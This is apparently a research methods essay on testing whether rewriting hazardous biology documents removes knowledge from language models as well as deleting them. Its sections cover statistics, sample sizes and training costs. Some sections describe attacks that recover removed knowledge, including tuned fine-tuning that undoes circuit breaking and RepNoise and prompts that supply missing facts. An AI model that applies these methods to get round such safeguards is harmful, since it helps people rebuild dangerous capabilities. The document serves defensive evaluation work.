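Most of the knowledge that rewriting seemed to remove was only hidden. An attacker who knew half of the facts, or just had an encyclopedia, could recover much of the rest.

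Excess gain can miss retained knowledge, so it has to be read along with the scores. The untouched arm gained 6 points, the same as the deleted arm, so its excess is zero. It certainly contained the facts, but its answers already reflected them before the fine-tuning. A rewritten arm that started at 58% could likewise show no excess while retaining everything. The final gap between the rewritten and deleted arms, 26 points here, is a better estimate of how much knowledge remained after rewriting.

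Deeb and Roger's recovery rate would be misleading in this example because it counts lucky guesses and test practice as recovered knowledge. The rate is 89% for the rewritten arm (57 ÷ 64) but still 48% for the deleted arm (31 ÷ 64), which never contained any of the facts. This problem hardly matters when the rate is near 100%, but rewriting could easily have a partial effect that puts the rate in the range where it does matter.

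### Tuning the attack for each arm

The result of a fine-tuning attack depends heavily on its settings, above all the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. If the rate is too low, the model barely changes, and if it's too high, training can damage the knowledge it is supposed to bring out. The best rate varies between models. Among Glarou and Jaggi's models trained with the AdamW optimizer, filtered ones recovered fastest at 0.0005 and suppressed ones at 0.001. Using 0.0005 for both would have made suppression look more resistant than it was.

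Poor fine-tuning settings can also make a defence look effective when it isn't. Deeb and Roger tested a model whose developers had used RepNoise, a technique meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After trying a wide range of learning rates and training lengths, they fine-tuned it to an accuracy as high as when they fine-tuned the original model.

The models in the rewriting and deletion arms were trained on different kinds of text, so the same attack may not work best on both. The team should search the same range of settings for every arm, including full and low-rank updates, and compare each arm under the attack that works best against it. If the best learning rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the range was too narrow. Glarou and Jaggi checked that the rates on either side of their best one did worse.

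The search should also vary the style of the fine-tuning text. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tends to need fewer examples when the examples share the format of the unlearning text. Facts learned from classroom lessons might come back more readily after training on other lessons than on laboratory notes. The test questions should vary too, because *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) points out that a model can suppress its answers to some forms of a question while retaining the knowledge.

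The small third set of facts is for choosing among these settings. Deeb and Roger instead picked the learning rate that gave the highest accuracy on the same questions they used for their reported scores, and took the best result from six passes through the training text. That probably inflated their scores somewhat and may account for part of the 31.2% in their control.

Even a well-tuned attack can miss facts that are still in the model. Deeb and Roger warn that their test might fail if each fact is hidden in a different part of the model's parameters. That seems unlikely for rewriting, since the same few lesson formats and warnings surround all the facts. The team can still check whether its attack is strong enough by applying circuit breaking to a copy of the untouched arm, which certainly contains the facts, and running the same search on it. If the score on the untouched facts doesn't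 return to near its original level, the attack is too weak, and a flat result in the rewritten arm would not show that the facts are gone.

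## Supplying the missing information in the prompt

A model that never learned the setting temperature of corvaline can still give it if the chemist's note is in the prompt. A user can paste the note in, or a search tool can find and add it automatically, which developers call retrieval. How well a model uses text in the prompt needs a separate test, because knowledge probes and fine-tuning only test what its parameters contain.

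*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes how a prompt can give a model knowledge that it has lost or never had. In the paper's example, a developer removes everything about tigers from a model. The model still knows what a cat is, as well as "big" and "striped", which it needs for zebras. If a user writes that a tiger is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. This would work even if the model had never been trained on tigers, which is the most thorough removal possible. Shumailov and colleagues therefore conclude that even perfect removal isn't enough, and that developers also have to filter what goes into a model and what comes out.

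The paper reports no experiments, and its tiger example makes supplying the missing information look easy because one short sentence can define a tiger. A hazardous procedure might take many pages to describe, and the user would have to find those pages first.

### A thousand questions, with and without the abstract

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their filtered models. They took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract but trivial with it, while experts would know the answers anyway. The models answered the questions both closed-book (without the abstract) and open-book (with the abstract in the prompt).

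Filtering alone did not stop models from doing well on the open-book test. Models that had also gone through circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, resisted answering correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and also gave them the abstracts, every defence they tested failed.

This isn't very surprising, since fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles alone had undone circuit breaking, and a filtered model without circuit breaking can read an abstract normally. The combined attack is harder to interpret if the fine-tuning used the WMDP papers, as the other attacks with hazardous text did. In that case, the models could have learned some answers during fine-tuning instead of reading them in the prompt, because the abstracts came from the same collection.

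It's also unclear how hard the questions were. The paper says the abstract should make them trivial, but the instructions to Claude specified questions that need deep understanding and "solid background knowledge" even with the paper to hand. If the questions were trivial, the test mostly measured whether a model can find the right sentence. But if they needed background knowledge, the filtered models must have got it somewhere, perhaps from ordinary biology. A team could find out by giving a sample of the questions and abstracts to people with no training in biology.

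### Good reading doesn't prove ignorance

Unlearning can damage a model's ability to use a fact when the prompt supplies it, as well as its ability to recall the fact. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two chat models on facts about invented authors and applied six unlearning methods. It then tested the models with questions about those invented authors, with and without the answer in the prompt, and a judge model scored the replies from 0 to 1. With the answer supplied, the smaller model scored 0.81 after one method and 0.00 after RMU, which left it replying with strings of nonsense.

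A model that never trained on text about the authors has no knowledge of them to suppress, so it should be able to understand a passage about them normally. If a model does badly on a subject both with and without a passage about it, but understands passages about all other subjects well, suppression is a more likely explanation than ignorance.

A model that fails the closed-book test and passes the open-book one may still have learned the facts. Peng and colleagues added a term to the unlearning objective that rewards a model for answering as the original model did whenever the passage is present. After RMU with this term, the smaller model scored 0.01 without the passage and 0.99 with it, just as a model that had never learned the facts could. If the rewritten arm shows this pattern, only the fine-tuning tests would show whether it retains the knowledge.

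### What rewriting might change

A model trained on rewritten documents could be better at using a passage in the prompt than a model trained with those documents deleted, because the rewrites keep vocabulary and background. This would matter most when the passage is incomplete.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the External and Parametric Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models*, found this pattern with facts about mobile phones. They trained two models, with 6 and 7 billion parameters, on documents about older phones, paraphrases of those documents, and questions and answers about them. They then asked the models questions, with passages that supplied all, some or none of the information needed. The table compares the share of complete answers from these models with the share from the same models without the training on older phones. All the models had the same practice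 at answering questions.

| What the passage supplied | ChatGLM, no background | ChatGLM, with background | Qwen, no background | Qwen, with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 38.3% | 33.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% |
| Part of the answer | 7.1% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 22.1% |
| Nothing useful | 3.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 20.0% |

Background training didn't help when the passage contained everything needed to answer. ChatGLM's five-point drop is three questions out of 60, so it may be chance. With partial passages, the share of complete answers more than doubled. The gains were smaller (1.5 and 7.8 points) on a looser measure that also accepted incomplete answers consistent with the sources.

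The training text in that experiment resembled faithful rewrites, since it included paraphrases and many questions with answers. The experiment suggests that a model trained on faithful rewrites would do as well as one trained with the documents deleted when the passage in the prompt states the answer, and would do better when the passage leaves something out. But the experiment used older models learning about phones, and the paraphrases carried no warnings.

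Deletion may also leave more background knowledge than expected. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on their models' internal activity and found that the filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered one, but were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model may therefore recognise a subject but miss the distinctions needed to understand a difficult passage. Rathi and Radford also note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned enough from occasional snippets of French to produce basic French when prompted. A few hazardous documents that slip past a filter could similarly give a model some knowledge for a prompt to build on.

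The warnings in the rewrites could have the opposite effect, because a model that has read thousands of lessons about dangerous substances might decline to answer when it sees a passage about one. Maini and colleagues found that rewriting made models comply with fewer harmful requests, but those requests didn't include a passage, so we can't tell from the existing data whether rewriting helps or hinders a model that is given one. Rewriting could make the model both better able to use the passage and less willing to answer, and the two effects could cancel out in a single score.

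### Grading the passages

The team can use the planted facts from the knowledge probes to control what each prompt supplies. Suppose the team planted the fact that corvaline, an invented resin, sets at 61 °C, but kept a second invented resin, brellite, out of the training data.

| Prompt | Example | What a correct answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | "At what temperature does corvaline set?" | Stored knowledge |
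| Passage with the answer | The same question after a note that gives 61 °C | Reading or stored knowledge |
| Passage that needs background | "Brellite sets at the same temperature as corvaline", then a question about brellite | Reading and stored knowledge |
| Irrelevant passage | The corvaline question after a note on a varnish that sets at 48 °C | Stored knowledge, and ignoring the note |
| Harmless biology passage | A paragraph about an invented tomato, then a question about it | Reading |

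The brellite question should separate the arms best, because a model trained on the original note or a faithful rewrite can combine the passage with what it knows, while a model trained on neither has to guess, however well it understands the passage. The team should also ask the question with both facts in the passage, because a small model might know the corvaline temperature but be unable to combine the two facts.

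The tomato passages should match the corvaline ones in length and difficulty. Suppose the deleted arm scores 88% on tomatoes and 86% on corvaline with the note supplied, while the rewritten arm scores 88% and 78%. The equal tomato scores indicate that both arms read equally well in general, but the rewritten arm drops ten points when the subject looks dangerous, compared with two for the deleted arm. That would suggest the warnings had made the rewritten arm cautious.

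The team should score each prompt in two ways, by comparing the probabilities of "61" and "48" and by letting the model write a free answer, to separate the model's willingness to answer from its ability. The passages should be written in several styles, like the frames in the knowledge probes.

A model given the note may still answer correctly from what it learned in training, without using the note. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) cites several studies in which systems ignored the passage and relied on what they had learned in training. The team can check for this by changing the temperature in the note to 48 °C and asking what temperature the note gives. If the model replies "61", it is relying on its training instead of the note.

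The team should then repeat all five prompts on the copies of each model fine-tuned on encyclopedia articles. If the rewritten arm's score on corvaline with the note rises from 78% to 86%, its caution offered little protection against someone who can retrain the model and find the note. Using encyclopedia articles also avoids the ambiguity in the earlier combined attack.

### Why a large gain is not a warning sign

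The obvious summary of these tests is the gain from context:

$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{open}} - A_{\text{closed}}$$

where *A* is accuracy with and without a passage that contains the answer. It's easy to misread. The invented results below assume that the rewrites kept the facts and had no effect on willingness. The last two columns show how often an attacker would get a correct answer after finding a suitable passage for half, or nine-tenths, of the facts.

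| Arm | Closed-book | Open-book | Gain | Passages for half | Passages for nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 60% | 90% | 30 points | 75% | 87% |
| Deleted | 28% | 86% | 58 points | 57% | 80% |
| Faithful rewrite | 56% | 90% | 34 points | 73% | 87% |

The deleted arm gains almost twice as much as the untouched one, but only because it started with so little knowledge. It's still the least useful model to an attacker in every column, so someone who ranked the arms by gain would wrongly conclude that deletion had made the model more dangerous.

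A small gain can be just as misleading. A model that goes from 27% closed-book to 31% open-book gains four points because it can't use the passage, while one that goes from 88% to 92% gains four because it already knew nearly everything. The team should therefore publish both accuracies and use the gain to describe how a model reached its open-book score.

If an attacker finds a passage for a fraction *q* of the facts, the expected accuracy is

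$$A(q) = q\,A_{\text{open}} + (1 - q)\,A_{\text{closed}}$$

As *q* rises, the advantage of deletion over leaving the documents alone shrinks from 32 points to 4. The real advantage may shrink faster, because the formula assumes that the model is equally likely to have learned the facts an attacker can find and the ones he can't. Facts that appear all over the web are easy both to find and to learn in training, so deletion would often remove knowledge that the attacker could have looked up.

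### How much retrieval adds

A person who can find the hazardous text can read it himself. O'Brien and colleagues make this point in a footnote, saying that a model with a search tool probably offers limited help to someone who could use the tool directly. This is a good reply to their own experiment if the questions were trivial for anyone holding the abstract, because then the filtered models gave the reader nothing he couldn't have found in a minute.

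The reply is weaker when much of the work remains after the user finds the text. A beginner may have the right paper and not understand it, or have 200 papers and not know which two to combine. A model can explain the jargon and read all 200 papers overnight. Even an expert who could do the reading would save time, as programmers do when they have a model write code they could write themselves. The more of a project a model can carry out unattended, the less it matters that its user could have read the sources.

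Testing people with the harmless planted facts would give a better idea of how much the model adds. One group would get the passages alone and another would get the passages and a model:

$$\text{help from the model} = A_{\text{person, passage and model}} - A_{\text{person and passage}}$$

This should be close to zero in every arm for the note that states 61 °C. For the brellite passage, people working alone or with the deleted arm's model would have to guess the missing temperature, while the faithful-rewrite model could supply it. If so, retrieval would add the most where rewriting had left background knowledge in the model.

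A filtered model's ability to use a passage in its prompt can also help a company that keeps the weights on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could connect the model to a database of dual-use research only for trusted users. Faithful rewriting would undermine this, because the model would already have learned much of the restricted knowledge. Rathi and Radford add that a capable model without the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length before answering, which would give the company's monitoring systems more text to check. Both safeguards stop working if the weights are made public.

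## Sample size, cost and what would count as equal

A team comparing rewriting with deletion will almost never get identical scores from the two arms. To decide whether rewriting leaves as little dangerous knowledge as deletion, it therefore has to choose in advance how large a gap it will accept. It then has to ask enough questions and train enough models to tell an acceptable gap from a larger one.

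### Turning two drops into a share

The share of the filtering effect, *S*, is the drop in hazardous knowledge from rewriting divided by the drop from deleting. On the 868 WMDP-Bio questions without shortcuts, the unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues scored 43.20% and the model with the weak filter scored 33.87%. Suppose a model trained on rewrites of the same documents had scored 40.00%. Then

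$$S = \frac{43.20 - 40.00}{43.20 - 33.87} = \frac{3.20}{9.33} \approx 34\%$$

That figure is very uncertain, because a different set of 868 questions would have given slightly different scores. The standard error, which measures this variation, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for an accuracy *p* on *n* questions, or about 1.6 to 1.7 points for each of these three scores. If the errors are independent, the share has a standard error of about 22 percentage points and a 95% interval from roughly −9% to 78%, so rewriting might have had no effect or most of the effect that deletion had.

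The problem gets worse when deletion has little effect. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, filtering lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points. At that size, a one-point change in the rewritten arm's score changes the share by 34 percentage points, compared with 11 when deletion lowers the score by 9.33 points. On a test of 868 questions, the 95% interval for a 2.9-point drop would run from about −1.5 to 7.3. That range includes zero, and the share is undefined if the drop is zero.

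A team should always publish both drops in points. It could calculate the share only when the drop from deletion is at least four times its standard error. The threshold of four is arbitrary, and the 9.33-point drop barely meets it.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Suppose the rewritten arm scores 37.0% and the deleted arm 33.9% on 868 questions. The usual test finds no significant difference, but the sample is too small to tell whether rewriting works as well as deletion. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1.4 to 7.6 points, and at the upper end, rewriting would have achieved only about a fifth of the filtering effect. Treating "no significant difference" as evidence of equality would also create a bad incentive, because a team could get that result more easily by asking only 100 questions.

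Drug trials face a similar problem when a new treatment is cheaper than the old one and only has to be about as good. They use a non-inferiority test, which puts the burden of proof on the new treatment. Here the team fixes a margin δ, the largest gap it will tolerate, and rewriting passes only if

$$(K_{\text{rewritten}} - K_{\text{deleted}}) + 1.645 \times \text{SE} < \delta$$

where SE is the standard error of the gap. If rewriting really leaves the score δ points higher than deletion does, it will pass only about 5% of the time. The test looks in one direction because nobody minds if rewriting removes more hazardous knowledge than deletion.

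A 3-point margin would be about a third of the 9.33-point drop, so passing would mean that rewriting had achieved roughly two-thirds or more of the filtering effect. A developer who plans to release the weights might want a stricter margin. Any margin has to be well below the effect of deletion. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model scored only 2.9 points above their filtered one, so with a 3-point margin and enough questions, leaving the documents alone could count as equal to deleting them.

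The team should also fix the margin before it sees any scores. Otherwise, after measuring a 4-point gap, it may settle on a 5-point margin because that makes the arms count as equal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its bounds in advance and also checks its test by comparing two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists. A team could run a similar check by comparing two deleted arms trained from different seeds, which should usually pass as equal. The untouched arm should fail when compared with a deleted arm.

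### How many questions

At an accuracy of about 34%, two independent scores on 868 questions differ with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.34 \times 0.66}{868}} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

That is too large for a 3-point margin. Even if the two arms tied exactly, the left side of the test would be about 3.7 points, and rewriting would fail. If the treatments were truly equal, rewriting would pass only about 37% of the time. This chance of passing is the test's power, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. To reach it, a team needs

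$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(1.645 + 0.842)^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.34 \times 0.66 \times 6.19}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}100 \text{ questions}$$

If rewriting is really one point worse than deletion, which is within the margin, the number of questions needed rises to about 6,900. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 in total.

Asking each of the 868 questions in four frames produces 3,472 answers, but the extra answers add less information than new questions would, because a model that knows a fact in one frame will often know it in the others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to correct standard errors for related questions. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. The team should treat all the frames for a fact as one cluster, along with any other questions that depend on the same information.

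Planted facts can reduce the number of questions needed. That number is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, and the margin can be wider when deletion has a larger effect. Suppose the untouched arm gets 58% of the planted facts right and the deleted arm gets 25%. If the margin is a third of that drop, or 11 points, about 190 independent facts would give 80% power. Planting each fact more often could increase the effect of deletion, so it may be better than writing thousands of extra questions.

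### Comparing the arms question by question

Both arms answer the same questions, and many of those questions are probably easy for both. Miller recommends calculating the difference between the arms on each question before averaging, so that this shared difficulty cancels out.

Suppose both arms get the same 195 of the 868 questions right and the same 473 wrong. Of the remaining 200, the rewritten arm gets 100 right and the deleted arm gets the other 100 right, so each scores 34%. Only the 200 questions on which they disagree contribute to the uncertainty, and the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{200}/868$, or about 1.6 points, instead of the 2.3 points obtained by treating the two scores as independent. This calculation only requires keeping each model's answers to individual questions.

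Scoring answers by probability instead of as right or wrong also helps. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, found that continuous scores had a much higher ratio of average score to random variation on every benchmark where they compared the two. That ratio makes some tests look better than they are, because a model that only guesses still averages about 25%. For this experiment, it is more useful to divide the gap between the untouched and deleted arms by the random variation, and choose the score that gives the highest result.

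### Why one run per arm isn't enough

Adding test questions gives a better estimate of what two particular models know, but it doesn't show whether another pair, trained the same way from different seeds, would differ by the same amount.

Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting parameters. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.57 points on multiple-choice MMLU, 0.80 on a set of 1,165 school science questions, and 2.15 on a test with only 100 questions. The science set has about as many questions as WMDP-Bio, so 0.8 points is a reasonable first guess for the standard deviation in this experiment. It may be too low, because all ten models read their data in the same order.

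The table shows how this affects a 3-point margin if the treatments are truly equal. The paired rows assume a correlation of 0.5 between the two arms' answers.

| Questions | Paired by question | Training runs per arm | Standard error of the gap | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 868 | No | Seed variation ignored | 2.3 | 37% |
| 868 | Yes | Seed variation ignored | 1.6 | 59% |
| 3,100 | No | Seed variation ignored | 1.2 | 80% |
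| 3,100 | No | 1 | 1.7 | 57% |
| 3,100 | Yes | 3 | 1.1 | 87% |

These figures are approximate, and the last two rows are probably a little pessimistic, since some of the seed variation would average out over more questions. But they assume that the team already knows how much results vary between seeds. If it had to estimate this from only three pairs of runs, the test's critical value would rise from 1.645 to 2.92, and power would fall sharply. Pooling the variation across all the arms gives a better estimate.

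Using the same seed in both arms may reduce the noise further. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares 3-billion-parameter models with and without an extra early stage of training on artificial data, using three seeds. The ordinary models' average score varied by 0.5 points across seeds, while the gain from the extra stage, measured within each seed, varied by 0.2. But on a grammar test the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single seed could have given the wrong sign.

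Fine-tuning may add more noise than benchmark sampling does. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a 1,000-question benchmark had a sampling error of ±3.4 points, and variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice as large. The fine-tuning attacks on each arm therefore need several repeats of their own, which take much less compute than pretraining.

A team that can't afford to repeat pretraining can repeat just the end of it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was 90% trained and finished it three times on different text. The average over ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, although scores on one commonsense test ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. This method misses any variation from the first 90% of training, so it gives a lower limit on the variation between full training runs.

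With seven arms, four frames and several attacks, some comparison will probably look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing language models, reanalysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models weren't significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The team should name one main comparison in advance, such as the faithful rewrite against deletion on planted facts, and treat the rest as supporting evidence.

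### Comparing treatments at several strengths

One filter and one kind of rewrite can differ simply because one treatment is stronger. These invented scores show the problem:

| Treatment | Hazardous questions correct | Harmless biology questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient deletion | 41% | 59% |
| Medium deletion | 35% | 55% |
| Strict deletion | 31% | 48% |
| Rewriting | 38% | 57% |

Rewriting's scores lie exactly halfway between those of lenient and medium deletion, so the developer could probably have got the same result by loosening the filter, without paying for any rewrites. Rewriting seems to offer something new only if it is compared with strict deletion alone, because it keeps nine more points of harmless biology and seven more points of hazardous knowledge. If rewriting had scored 35% and 58%, it would have beaten medium deletion, with three more points of harmless knowledge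 for the same hazardous score.

The team should therefore plot hazardous knowledge against harmless knowledge for at least three strengths of each treatment. It can vary the strength of deletion by changing the classifier's threshold, as Rathi and Radford did for filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. It can vary the strength of rewriting by using the same lists of flagged documents and changing how many technical claims the rewrites keep, as measured by the audit.

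Two strengths would be too few, because the trade-off may not be linear. When Glarou and Jaggi increased the strength of their suppression method, the models at first became harder to teach medicine while losing little general ability. Beyond a certain point, the models kept losing general ability but became barely any harder to teach medicine. A comparison made only beyond that point would make almost any gentler treatment look good.

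### What it would cost

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that each of their training runs took $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ floating-point operations. That is about 15,600 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, or five days on 128 of them. A $476,000 computing contract covered all their pretraining runs.

Their most compute-intensive filter added 0.83% to the computation of one run. About half of that was for generating text to train the classifier. Rewriting takes more computation than filtering because a language model has to write a new version of each flagged document.

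Suppose 5% of the 550 billion training tokens are flagged. An 8-billion-parameter model then reads 27.5 billion tokens and, if the rewrites are as long as the originals, writes another 27.5 billion. Each token takes about two FLOPs per parameter, so the total is

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (55 \times 10^9) = 8.8 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOPs}$$

| Item | FLOPs | Share of one training run |
|---|---|---|
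| One training run | $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ | 100% |
| Building and running the filter | $2.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.83% |
| Rewriting with an 8-billion-parameter model | $8.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 2.8% |
| Rewriting with a 70-billion-parameter model | $7.7 \times 10^{21}$ | 25% |

The estimate assumes one rewrite per document and no failed attempts. It leaves out the instructions given with each document and the extra computation for long documents. It is also a poor guide to cost, because models usually use processors less efficiently when they write text than when they train. At training efficiency, the 8-billion-parameter job would take about 440 processor-hours. At a tenth of that efficiency, it would take 4,400, which is still less than a third of the processor-hours for a training run.

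The team pays for each set of rewrites once and can use it with every seed. Selective rewrites and neutral paraphrases would each be another set to pay for. The audit requires people who can recognise a disguised technical detail, and in a small experiment their wages might cost more than the computing.

### Starting small

It makes sense to start with small models, which cost almost nothing to train, and pay for large ones only if the results from the small ones are inconclusive. The prices below cover only training and assume $3 per processor-hour and the efficiency O'Brien and colleagues achieved.

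| Stage | Models | Training runs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens, planted facts | Seven arms, five seeds | $2,000 |
| 2 | 1.5 billion parameters, 30 billion tokens, planted facts | Untouched arm plus three strengths each of deletion and rewriting, three seeds | $12,000 |
| 3 | 6.9 billion parameters, annealing only, from the released filtered checkpoint | Four arms, three seeds | $51,000 |
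| 4 | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Untouched, deleted and rewritten arms, three seeds | $420,000 |

The early stages should compare the probabilities of true and false answers, and WMDP-Bio becomes useful at stage 3.

The team could make stage 1 even cheaper by testing several treatments in one model. It would randomly assign planted facts to documents that it leaves alone, deletes or rewrites, then train on the combined corpus. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) shows that one pretraining run can hold several experiments, provided they don't affect one another, and proposes a way to check this beforehand with short runs of further training. The check would matter here because rewritten lessons might also make facts from the untouched documents easier to recall. Allen-Zhu and Li found this kind of spillover between biographies.

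The team should write down a stopping rule before stage 1, with the margin at each stage set to a third of the deletion effect it expects there:

- If deletion lowers the score by less than four standard errors, stop and repair the test. Larger models would only make the same mistake at a higher price.
- If the whole 95% interval for the gap lies above the margin, stop testing that kind of rewrite. Faithful rewriting has failed, and the money would be better spent on selective rewriting.
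- If rewriting passes the non-inferiority test, go on to the next stage.
- If the result is unclear, add seeds or facts once. If it's still unclear, report that and go no further.

A team that tests its results twice has two chances to pass by luck. Using a critical value of 1.96 instead of 1.645 both times keeps the total risk at about 5%. Only the last stage should support a claim of equality, because the earlier stages are for deciding whether to continue.

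### How far small models can predict large ones

A failure in small models is probably better evidence about large models than a pass is. If a 0.5-billion-parameter model learns planted facts from faithful rewrites, a larger one will very likely learn them too, since larger models generally need fewer examples. But if the small model learns nothing from the rewrites, it may have been too weak to pick up facts from a few lines of classroom dialogue, and a larger model might still learn them.

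The published trends don't settle this, and none of them concerns rewriting. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, a range of about two orders of magnitude in compute. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, their largest model would have needed roughly a sixtieth of the compute of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 550 billion tokens. Extrapolating even to stage 4 would therefore span nearly as wide a range as they measured. Glarou and Jaggi also found favourable trends up to about 1 billion parameters, but they pretrained each model with a single seed and warn that the trends may not hold for larger models or truly hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size.

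Multiple-choice scores are especially risky to extrapolate. Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model whose MMLU accuracy jumped after about 800 billion tokens. Their 7-billion-parameter models scored about 26% on the multiple-choice version, which is close to guessing, but 37% on a cloze version of the same questions. A forecast based on the multiple-choice scores would have missed knowledge the models already had.

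A reasonable precaution is to predict the share of the filtering effect at each new size before training the models. If the results at stages 3 and 4 fall within the predicted ranges, it seems fair to extend the trend to models trained with perhaps ten times as much compute. Extending it to the largest commercial models would be little better than guessing.
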